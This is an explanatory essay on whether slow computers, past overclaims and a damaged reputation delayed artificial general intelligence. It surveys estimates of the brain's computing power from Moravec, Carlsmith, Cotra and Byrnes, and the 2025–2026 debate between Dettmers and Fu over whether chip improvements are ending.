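# Hardware limits, past overclaims and the pace of artificial general intelligence

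## The argument that AGI was held back by slow computers and a bad reputation

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or surpasses people across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as playing chess or diagnosing an illness. The people who founded AI as a field in the 1950s wanted to build the general kind. Herbert Simon, one of the founders, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. They could not do so by 1985, or by 2005, and researchers who still cared about the original goal had to explain why. Some blamed slow computers, the unpopularity of general intelligence compared with narrow AI, and the credibility the field had lost through earlier exaggerated promises. Others thought that the right ideas were missing, and that faster machines or more money would have changed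 little.

Compute is the amount of calculation available to or used by an AI system. Engineers measure it in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and they measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Present-day AI systems need compute for both training and inference. Training produces a model, usually by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the model does well on examples. Inference is running the model afterwards. The amounts of compute needed for each can differ enormously, and a computer that runs a model easily may be far too weak to train it.

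### Where the argument comes from

The term AGI became widely used through Goertzel and Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence*, published in November 2006. According to *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023), the AI researchers Ben Goertzel, Shane Legg and Peter Voss coined the term in 2002 for the book's title, though Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997 when writing about automated warfare. In the book's introductory chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that work on AGI had got "a bit of a bad reputation", as if it were like building a perpetual motion machine. They thought the comparison unfair because well-established physics counts against perpetual motion, whereas human brains are arrangements of atoms that already display general intelligence. Making another such arrangement was therefore,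 in their view, an engineering problem, though a very hard one.

Pennachin and Goertzel also say in the same passage that few researchers worked on AGI because the problem had proved so difficult. Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he last updated in February 2026, similarly says that mainstream AI moved towards special-purpose systems in the 1970s and 1980s partly because people had recognised how hard the general problem was. This is a problem for the argument about reputation, because researchers put off by the difficulty might have stayed away even if AGI had had a spotless reputation.

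Pennachin and Goertzel make only limited claims about hardware. They call the computers of the time far too weak to simulate a human brain down to the atom, though they thought it plausible that this would become feasible around 2030 to 2050. As they moved from an early system called Webmind to its successor, Novamente, they increasingly found it sensible to replace brain-like designs with ones that ran efficiently on the computers they had. Hardware therefore influenced their designs, but this doesn't mean it made AGI impossible.

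In 2012 David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computation, published an essay saying that the AGI enterprise "has made no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence". A post on the forum LessWrong, *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, quotes the line and disputes it. Deutsch thought the field lacked a philosophical idea. Goertzel replied in *The Real Reasons We Don't Have AGI Yet* that weak hardware was the main cause of the slow progress, followed by scant funding. He added what he called the integration bottleneck, the difficulty of getting many components to work together as one mind.

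### Two claims about hardware

"Computers were too slow" can mean that no existing machine could have run an AGI, whatever the program (the capacity claim). It can also mean that slow machines make experiments slow, so researchers need more years to find out which programs work (the pace claim). Goertzel held the pace claim, and he accepted that the hardware of 2012 might be enough to run an AGI. These views are consistent. Even on a machine just good enough to run the finished program, finding that program may still take decades, because the search consists mostly of running programs that fail.

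As an invented example, suppose a line of research needs 1,000 experiments, run one after another, and each takes a week of computer time. The work takes about 19 years, and machines ten times as fast cut it to about two. If the researchers also need a week after each run to understand the result and write the next program, the work takes 38 years on the slow machine and 21 on the fast one. Even an infinitely fast machine would leave 19. The claim that slow computers held back AGI is therefore strong only where researchers were waiting for the computer rather than for someone to think of something.

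Goertzel later repeated the claim about pace in Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, an interview he gave after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5. He said that more compute and data had drawn in attention and funding, and that all this was letting people try more AGI ideas. But his example was of AI tools that had helped him write about ten small test programs before breakfast, each of which would once have taken him half a day. He put the gain at a factor of 20 to 50, though this is only his impression of his own productivity. The tools saved researcher time, which faster hardware alone could not reduce in the calculation above.

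John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, bluntly rejected the claim that computers were too slow to be intelligent. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He gave no calculation for this, and he acknowledged that some people wanted much faster computers as well as new ideas. He said that most AI researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that for this reason nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come.

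### How far hardware can stand in for ideas

The mathematics in Pennachin and Goertzel's chapter suggests that computing power and ideas can to some extent substitute for each other, so slow hardware and missing ideas are overlapping explanations for the slow progress of AGI.

Marcus Hutter mathematically defined an idealised agent, AIXI, that does as well as possible at maximising a given measure of success in an unknown environment, but needs infinite computing power. A restricted version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a length *l* that run within a time *t*. Pennachin and Goertzel describe a simple system that works in roughly this way. It records everything it has sensed and its own internal state, searches all programs shorter than *l* for the one with the highest expected score given that record, and installs the winner as its main program. The design contains almost no insight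 into thinking, and it needs an absurdly fast computer. There are 2^*l* programs of length *l* bits, so at 1,000 bits, about the length of a sentence, there are some 10^301 candidates, compared with perhaps 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Pennachin and Goertzel conclude that creating AGI is basically a problem of "space and time efficiency". On this view, an idea is a way to avoid searching most of the possible programs. McCarthy reached much the same conclusion. He wrote that whenever a computer needs a great deal of calculation to do as well as a person, its designers have failed to understand the mechanism that lets the person do the task efficiently. His example was chess, where programs made up for the mechanisms they lacked by doing thousands of times as much computation as a person, or many millions of times as much in the case of IBM's Deep Blue.

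His other example was Go. McCarthy thought Go programs were bad because nobody had worked out how players divide the board into smaller positions and then consider how these interact. He called this a "scandalous weakness" and expected research to overcome it sooner or later. Researchers did so with neural networks. Voss and Jovanović attribute the run of successes that includes Go to researchers having figured out how to build such networks with massive amounts of data and computing power. The method was new but would have been useless on old machines, so both those who blame missing ideas and those who blame slow computers can cite it.

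The efficiency result assumes that intelligence consists of maximising some function of a system's behaviour. Pennachin and Goertzel state this assumption openly, and Deutsch rejects it.

### The missing idea, and the integration bottleneck

Deutsch thinks AGI is possible. He argues that any universal computer can emulate the computations of any other, so a computer with enough time and memory can do whatever a brain does in thinking. But nobody has the program. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) takes from the philosopher Karl Popper the view that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising the guesses. Methods that only adjust the probabilities of existing hypotheses cannot do this, because they never produce a new one. He says narrow AI has moved in the opposite direction, because every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's first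 design in 1948 has come from restricting the program's search more tightly to moves that serve a fixed goal. An AGI would have to be able to drop the goal or invent another game. Deutsch concludes that no fixed test can define success for such a program, and that the technique of setting a testable objective and training towards it "will have to be dropped". He also argues that adding more functions will never produce generality.

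If Deutsch is right, neither faster chips nor a better reputation would have brought AGI nearer, since they would only have produced more of the wrong kind of work. Events since 2019 count against the practical side of this claim. Companies kept the technique Deutsch wanted dropped, applied vastly more compute to it, and got models that write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation, which makes them far more general than a chess engine. Deutsch can answer that they still do not think in his sense. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he holds that human thinking is mainly about choosing one's motivations. He accepts a test proposed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which a future model would provide convincing evidence by solving quantum gravity and explaining why it had picked that problem and how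 it reached the answer. His position is coherent, but a machine could match people across most cognitive tasks, and do nearly all the work they do, without passing that test.

Goertzel's integration bottleneck is a more modest rival explanation. Methods for perception, memory, reasoning and the other parts of a mind may already exist, but they are hard to combine because the behaviour of the whole depends sensitively on every part. Pennachin and Goertzel had reported this problem from their work on Novamente in 2006. Plugging together modules from different schools of AI did not work, and they had to reinvent most of the borrowed ideas to make them fit. If this is the real obstacle, hardware and money matter a good deal after all, since people can test such a system only by building and running all of it.

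Large language models seem like a counterexample, because so much of their ability came from training one kind of network on more data. Goertzel replies, in the Digital Disruption interview, that the products people use already combine the model with other components, such as a program that checks proofs, an interpreter that runs its code and returns the errors, or a store of documents it can search. He thinks most AGI researchers expect such a combination, but disagree about whether the language model will be 80% of it or 20%. His description of the products seems fair, but it is less clear that integration was ever the bottleneck, given how much the language model achieved before anyone attached much to it.

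### From overclaim to slow progress

The argument about reputation has several steps. Researchers overclaimed, saying publicly that AI did or soon would do things that the results did not bear out. The results disappointed funders. The field lost credibility, and with it money and recruits, most visibly in the AI winters, the periods when funding and interest fell. With less money and fewer people, progress slowed. Each step needs its own evidence, and some are much easier to support than others.

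There is little doubt that AI researchers overclaimed, and Simon's forecast is one example. It is harder to show that people were disappointed with general intelligence in particular, since commercial narrow systems disappointed their investors too. Pennachin and Goertzel point to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national computing programme of the 1980s that they class as an attempt at true AGI. They think that it failed because it had no theory of mind behind it, and that much of the research community wrongly concluded that building integrated general systems is a bad idea. They offer no evidence that other researchers drew this conclusion beyond their own acquaintance with the field.

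To show that AGI lost recruits, one would want to find people who were interested in it but stayed away or kept quiet. This would be stigma in the strict sense, a loss of standing that makes people avoid, hide or refuse to fund a line of work whatever its merits. Goertzel (2007) gives some testimony of this, reporting that at a workshop he had helped to organise the year before, he found many academics were more interested in general intelligence than they "commonly liked to admit" in academic company. Wang likewise describes general-purpose systems as having become "less taboo" by about 2007, which implies a taboo before then.

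The last step, from less money and fewer people to slower progress, is the one I would expect a sceptic to attack.

Voss and Jovanović say that only a tiny number of AI researchers work directly on AGI, and that there may never have been a project with both the right theory and enough money. But they count work as AGI research only if it is an identified step in a detailed overall plan for AGI, and they explicitly exclude generative AI, so none of the work on language models counts. If language models turn out to be a step toward AGI, then the popularity of narrow AI helped fund much of the progress. Voss and Jovanović also describe a "Narrow AI Trap", in which pressure for quick results pushes even avowed AGI projects into using the programmers' cleverness to beat a benchmark. It isn't clear that more money would have helped if it came with the same pressure. Unlike Goertzel, they think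 hardware may no longer be a major bottleneck.

Goertzel, Pennachin and Voss were all running AGI projects that needed funds, so they stood to benefit from the explanation that a lack of funds had held AGI back. In 2007 Goertzel said powerful AGI could quite possibly arrive by 2020 if there was a concerted funding effort. He also expected a single striking result, which he later called an "AGI Sputnik", to attract the money. Large sums did come, but mostly for methods other than his, so the forecast was never cleanly tested.

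### What "slowed" means

The claim that slow computers held back AGI is a counterfactual. It means that AGI would have come sooner if computers had been faster and all else had been the same. The delay is the time between that earlier date and the actual one.

Suppose AGI needs a sufficiently powerful computer, which arrives in year *H*, and a certain idea, which arrives in year *I*. AGI then arrives in the later of the two years, max(*H*, *I*). If *H* is 2010 and *I* is 2030, having the idea ten years earlier would bring AGI forward by ten years, but having the computer earlier would make no difference. If both years are 2030, AGI would arrive ten years earlier only if both the computer and the idea did. Someone who tested the two causes one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had delayed AGI.

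The capacity claim is that *H* is the later date. The pace claim is that *I* depends on hardware, because people find ideas by running experiments. The reputation argument is that *I* depends on money and people. Money buys machines as well as salaries, so a field with a bad reputation may also work on worse computers than it could have had. All three can be true, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against another.

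The condition "all else the same" is hardest to apply to the overclaims. If the founders of AI had promised less, funders might have been less disappointed in the 1970s, but they might also have supported less research in the 1960s. The net effect of the overclaims on funding could therefore have been positive or negative.

### The position in December 2026

Several companies now state AGI as their goal, general-purpose models do advanced mathematics and help to build their successors, and few researchers need to hide an interest in the subject. Wang records that some researchers argue AGI has already arrived, but he treats all such announcements as personal opinions because there is no agreed definition. Goertzel, in his interview, expected human-level AGI around 2029, give or take two or three years. Much of the dispute is therefore about the past, such as whether the computers of 1977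 or 2006 could have run an AGI and how many years the bad reputation delayed it. It is still an open question whether hardware limits the pace and whether another round of broken promises could drive funding away again.

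## Estimates of how much computing power general intelligence needs

Whether the computers of 1977 could have run an AGI depends on how much compute an AGI needs. The human brain is the only undisputed example of general intelligence, so researchers have tried to estimate how fast a computer must be to match it. The most thorough attempt is *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed, a million times as much, at under 10%. He warns readers to treat all his numbers as tentative.

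### Counting neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron, or nerve cell, signals by firing a brief electrical pulse called a spike, which affects other neurons through connections called synapses. Carlsmith's main method assumes that what happens inside a cell matters to thinking only if it changes the signals the cell sends. A program that reproduced the signals could then leave out the rest of the biology. The core of the calculation is:

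FLOP/s = number of synapses × average spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so synapses receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second. A simple model of how each spike affects the receiving neuron would take one FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. For example, 10^14 synapses, one spike a second and 10 FLOP per spike give 10^15 FLOP/s. A program that imitates the brain must also compute when each neuron fires. At 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10^11 neurons, this also takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

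Carlsmith estimates learning and the brain's other signals, such as slower chemical ones, separately, but he guesses that neither adds much. The science is unsettled, and neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving. Scaling up one very detailed artificial network that imitates a single neuron would imply about 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. But neurons are noisy and partly redundant, so modelling every one may be unnecessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower figure more convincing.

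Hans Moravec, then working on computer vision at Stanford, made a cruder count in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He assumed 40 billion neurons that could each switch between firing and not firing every thousandth of a second, which gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second. By the same measure, the PDP-10, a mainframe commonly used in AI laboratories, could process at most about 10^7, and he called the gap a factor of a million. His result is close to Carlsmith's partly by luck, because he assumed a firing rate at least a thousand times higher but ignored the thousand or more synapses that each neuron has, and the two differences roughly cancel.

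### Scaling up from the retina

Another approach is to find a piece of the brain whose job a computer can already do, measure what the computer needs, and multiply:

FLOP/s for the brain = FLOP/s for the piece × (size of the brain ÷ size of the piece)

Moravec's 1976 essay estimated how much computing power human vision needs. He assumed that the eye delivers ten images a second, each of a million points, and estimated that the visual part of the brain performs about a thousand simple operations on each image, such as sharpening edges, or 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. He cut this to 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

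The better-known version starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. According to *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), the retina detects edges or motion at a million points about ten times a second, and a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions a second.

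Both the retina estimate and the step of scaling it up to the brain are weak. The brain's size relative to the retina can be measured in several ways. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he got 10^13 in the 1980s by scaling with the number of neurons, and ten times more when he switched to volume. Carlsmith considered mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and found scaling factors from 1,000 to 1,000,000, so the same retina estimate gives anything from 10^12 to 10^15. The retina also does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it can anticipate movement and adapt to different light. Neural networks that predict its output more fully seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, which would put the brain at 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight because the networks may be doing far more arithmetic than the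 task requires.

He also based an estimate on the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition network running at ten pictures a second, about the human rate, uses 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle case assumes that a network would need 100 times more to match a person, and that the task uses between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls the inputs "very made-up", and his full range runs from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

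Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), he rated Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, or a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and one three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible if Deep Blue had needed a tenth of the computing power.

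### Energy and communication

Physics might set an upper limit on the computing power needed. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so the principle limits it too. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do about 10^21 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, or 10^19 if its multiplying circuits worked like present ones.

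The brain might not erase many bits when it computes, so this is not strictly an upper limit on what a computer would need to match it. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that the true requirement is far lower. In 1976, Moravec had concluded that the brain was only about a hundred-millionth as efficient as thermodynamics allows.

The last method estimates how fast the brain moves information and how much arithmetic usually goes with that much traffic. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike crossing a synapse as one step along a link in a network, which gave 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, and multiplying the two gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a looser comparison, in which the brain moved information no better than a V100, a $10,000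 graphics chip that does 10^14 FLOP/s. That would suggest 10^14 FLOP/s or less for the brain. Carlsmith vetted neither estimate, and they differ by a factor of at least 100.

### One second of thought

Suppose that a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s and that a computer imitates it operation by operation. A computer that does 10^6 operations a second would need 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to reproduce one second of thought. If the brain does only 10^13 FLOP/s, the same computer would need 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

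In Moravec's *Rise of the Robots*, the computers available to robotics researchers ran at about 1 MIPS, or 10^6 instructions per second, throughout the 1970s and 1980s. Computers got cheaper over those two decades, but the ones in laboratories did not get faster. Speeds then passed 10 and 100 MIPS in the 1990s and reached 1,000 in the best desktop machines. A fair example for 2012 is the Nvidia GTX 580, the graphics card on which researchers trained the image-recognition network AlexNet, at about 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A top gaming card in 2026 does about 10^14 FLOP/s.

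| Machine | Operations per second | One second of thought, if the brain does 10^13 FLOP/s | If 10^15 | If 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research computer, 1970s | 10^6 | 116 days | 32 years | 3,200 years |
| Workstation, mid-1990s | 10^8 | 28 hours | 116 days | 32 years |
| Graphics card, 2012 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 6 seconds | 10 minutes | 17 hours |
| Gaming card, 2026 | 10^14 | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |

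The comparison is rough because an instruction on an old mainframe is not quite the same as a FLOP, and because it ignores memory. Even so, nobody could have developed a brain-like program in the 1970s by running it and seeing what it did. By 2012, however, about 600 of those graphics cards would have supplied 10^15 FLOP/s, and many companies could have afforded that many. Goertzel's concession that the hardware of 2012 might be enough to run an AGI therefore looks reasonable. Since about 2022, a single data-centre chip has been able to do 10^15 low-precision operations a second.

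### Why training may need far more

These figures are for running a finished program. Training one means running it an enormous number of times. In his full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith gives the example of an image network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

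Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, asked in 2020 how much training it would take to produce "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. This definition differs slightly from that of AGI, but forecasters have generally used her estimates for both. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in computing, summarises her method as treating the brain as already trained and asking how much compute that training took.

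One way to estimate the requirement is to count the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, it performs about 10^24 FLOP by age 32, or in about 10^9 seconds. Cotra's median for this approach was much higher, about 10^28 FLOP, partly because things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She gave the approach a weight of 5%. Google's 2022 language model PaLM used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in training, more than the unadjusted lifetime figure, but was far from matching a person.

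The other extreme is to count evolution as part of the training, since a baby's brain already has a structure that took natural selection hundreds of millions of years to produce. Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any one time, each with roughly the computing power of a nematode worm, and arrived at 10^41 FLOP, 10 trillion times her lifetime figure. She gave this estimate a weight of 10% and gave 65% to intermediate estimates for a neural network about as powerful as a brain, with central values from 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. Those depend heavily on how long it takes to tell whether a change in the network's behaviour was an improvement, which could be a second or several years.

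Cotra turned her compute estimates into dates by projecting spending, the price of computing and algorithmic progress. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050, and it now looks much too late. Alexander (2026) reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that she roughly foresaw the growth in spending and the fall in prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She had expected the compute needed for a given result to fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, but the actual factor was about 3. Effective compute, which combines hardware and methods, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, a difference that compounds to more than 200-fold over five years. Putting the observed rates into a later model built on hers moves its AGI date to about 2030.

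Alexander concludes that the brain comparisons did fairly well. The LessWrong essay *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating how much compute AGI requires was the hard part, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Events have clearly tested only the growth rates. Cotra has continued to find her forecasts too cautious, writing in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that predictions she had made about software engineering that January already felt "much too conservative".

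Older and simpler forecasts have held up better. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s, by comparing the speed of computers with that of the brain and ignoring training. Moravec's dates were less accurate. In 1976 he expected that a million dollars would buy computing power equivalent to a brain's within ten years. By the late 1990s he was predicting that a $1,000 personal computer would perform 10^14 operations a second in about 2030, and gaming computers came close to that speed by 2023, at a somewhat higher price. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, but now prefers to extrapolate from the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which is more direct evidence than a comparison with the brain.

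### Were the old computers fast enough?

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford, disagreed with the 1976 essay. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he wrote that the machines of the day, if "well enough programmed", could match people in intelligence and perhaps in vision. He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would be enough even on machines a billion times more powerful. His 2007 remark that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough therefore restated a view he had held when those computers were new.

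McCarthy also had a good argument against Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known and lacked only the computing power, which he called "simply false". By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 should process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days, and a newer model should take about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he could have shown the method working slowly if it existed.

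That answers the claim that the programs were already available, but not the claim that slow machines delay their discovery, since a researcher who has to wait two days to see each mistake will make little progress. McCarthy partly conceded this second point, writing that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase" that Moravec wanted. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec granted that the hardware of the time could seem sufficient for reasoning, but he called the idea "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. The main memory of his PDP-10 held a little over one megabyte.

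In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, a 1978 essay, Moravec wrote that his colleagues had swept the inadequacy of their computers "under the rug", partly for fear that AI would look impractical and lose funding. He offered no testimony from anyone else. If he was right, concern for the field's reputation made its hardware problem worse, because he also wrote that researchers settled for less powerful computers than they could have had.

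Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues that the requirements are modest. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) put a 75% probability on one high-end gaming computer, with a card doing 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, being enough to run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. This assumes that people have already known how to build such an AGI for a few years and have made it more efficient. He starts from Carlsmith's count but uses the lower number of synapses and one FLOP per spike, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. He would then divide this by perhaps another 100, because a programmer who understands what the neurons are computing can compute it directly. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster directly than by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. Byrnes admits that he doesn't justify the size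 of this last factor.

Byrnes's argument about memory is more original. A brain has 100 trillion synapses, but he estimated that an adult stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information, the total from keeping 100 bits every second for 25 years. A graphics card can read that much 100 times a second. After a reader reminded him that some people have memorised thousands of books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. He kept his headline probability, though he had assumed a card with only 16 gigabytes of memory.

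Even Byrnes's lower figure is a problem for McCarthy's position. It is nearly ten thousand times the main memory of Moravec's PDP-10, and reading 10 gigabytes through that machine's disk channel would have taken about three and a half hours. Better programming can often reduce the arithmetic needed, but a person's knowledge of the world has to be stored somewhere. McCarthy would have had to argue that human-level intelligence needs only a small part of that knowledge.

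### Why speed alone may not help

Many problems in AI involve searching through sequences of choices. If there are 30 choices at each step, roughly the number in chess, then there are 30 × 30 = 900 sequences of two steps, 27,000 of three, and 30^*d* of *d* steps. Computer scientists call this growth the combinatorial explosion. A machine that is 1,000 times faster can examine 1,000 times as many sequences in the same time, but because 1,000 is about 30^2.03, it can search only about two steps further ahead. The millionfold increase that Moravec wanted would add about four steps.

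An idea can help much more. Looking ten steps ahead means examining 30^10, or about 6 × 10^14, sequences. If someone recognises a good halfway point, they can search for one five-step plan to reach it and another to go on from there. That means examining only 2 × 30^5, or about 5 × 10^7, sequences, which is 12 million times fewer. Moravec's essay similarly argues that design effort grows exponentially with the size of each stage but only linearly with the number of stages, so engineers and evolution both build complicated things out of smaller parts. The difficulty is knowing where to divide the problem, and faster hardware does not directly provide that knowledge.

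The explosion is a poor basis for estimating the computing power needed for tasks that involve no such search. The work needed to sharpen an image grows only in proportion to the number of points in it, so a computer 1,000 times faster can handle 1,000 times as many points. Moravec was thinking mainly of vision and McCarthy of reasoning, which accounts for a good part of their disagreement.

### What a brain can and cannot show

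Carlsmith compares his project to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. By studying the old bridge, an engineer might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough. She would not learn the minimum number needed, because a better design might use far fewer. Similarly, a sound estimate of what the brain does shows that a certain amount of compute is enough for some program, though that program might be extremely hard to find.

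Christiano, quoted by Byrnes, points out that a system much smaller than an insect's brain can now play chess much better than any person. People had thought of chess as a use of their full intelligence, but the brain did not evolve to play it. The brain did not evolve for science or programming either, so a machine built for those might also need much less computing power than a brain, though nobody knows how much less.

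A different design may also need more computation than the brain. Byrnes's main doubt about his own estimate is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of computation, and will make up for it with scale. The brain figures would then be too low for any AGI that people actually build, even if they are right about brains. The figures also cannot refute McCarthy. If a brain does 10^15 FLOP/s, a 1970s computer could not have imitated it at any useful speed, but a very different program might still have achieved general intelligence with less computation.

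## Whether hardware will limit progress from here

Most of the brain-based estimates suggest that present computers are fast enough to run an AGI. Training one may take far more compute, and AI companies have counted on having far more every year. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This growth cannot go on indefinitely, but people disagree about how soon it will stop and whether researchers, human or artificial, could then keep making progress with the hardware they had.

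### Dettmers's case that chips have stopped improving

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers argued that hardware gains were close to ending. Dettmers works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI and is known for methods that let AI models run on less precise numbers.

Dettmers starts from the fact that a chip must bring numbers from memory to the circuits that multiply them. He says the resources this takes rise with the square of the distance. His example is the cache, a small store of memory on the chip itself. Chips have several, all using the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because data has further to travel. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help far less with moving data. Memory has therefore taken a growing share of the chip, and he now calls the area left for calculation trivial. He thinks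 a manufacturer could easily build a chip that did 10^19 operations a second, but could not supply it with data.

According to Dettmers, graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculation, reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains came from features that a manufacturer can add only once, most importantly lower precision. A number stored in 8 bits takes half the memory of one stored in 16, and a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on it. Manufacturers have gone from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, so only two more halvings are possible before they reach a single bit. Dettmers's experiments persuaded him that further changes would save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He gave up this line of research in August 2024, partly because he thought its returns were diminishing. He expected improvements in how chips work together in a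 rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

His last premise is that linear progress needs exponential resources. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to a model's score, three such steps take 1,000 times the compute. Dettmers says that exponentially improving chips used to offset this, so developers got steady gains for roughly steady costs. Once chips stop improving, costs have to grow exponentially to sustain the same gains. He concludes that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left", though he gives no calculation for that figure. He also doesn't expect a new design to help much, because he considers the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, close to the physical optimum.

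### Fu's reply

Dan Fu replied to Dettmers within days in an essay called *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and is a vice-president of Together AI, which sells computing for AI and would lose business if people believed that more computing was useless. Dettmers builds small, cheap models, so his conclusion suits his own work too. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises the essay, Fu mainly argues that developers waste most of the hardware they have. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' computing capacity, and inference often uses less than 10%. He also argues that the models of late 2025 reflected older chips, because developers had not yet trained any models on the new clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest chips.

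Raising hardware use from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain, though nobody gets full use. Even a fivefold gain would equal only one year of growth in training compute at the recent rate, and developers could make this gain only once. Fu's figure is therefore a good answer to the claim that present hardware allows no further gains, but it doesn't show that growth can continue for long.

The problem Dettmers describes also partly explains why chips run below capacity. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second and read about 3.3 × 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so it must do about 300 operations per byte to run at full speed. When a language model writes for one user, the chip reads each of the model's numbers, typically two bytes long, and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. That is one operation per byte, or about 0.3% of the chip's capacity.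 Companies raise this figure by serving many users at once, so that the chip does more operations with each number it reads.

But better software can reduce this data movement. Fu helped to develop FlashAttention, which reorganises one of the transformer's main calculations so that intermediate results stay on the chip. It gives the same answer several times faster on the same hardware. Fu said in a debate with Dettmers on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), that AI agents had become good enough to help write such low-level code, which he regards as among the hardest programming work. If he is right, AI agents can help recover some of the wasted hardware capacity.

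### What the measurements show

Dettmers's claim that chips stopped getting much better value after 2018 is wrong on the usual measure. Epoch AI earlier estimated that leading AI chips became about 30% more cost-effective each year, doubling every 2.6 years. Its newer estimate, for chips bought since 2023, is 49% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016, after inflation, but does roughly 200 times as much calculation, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much.

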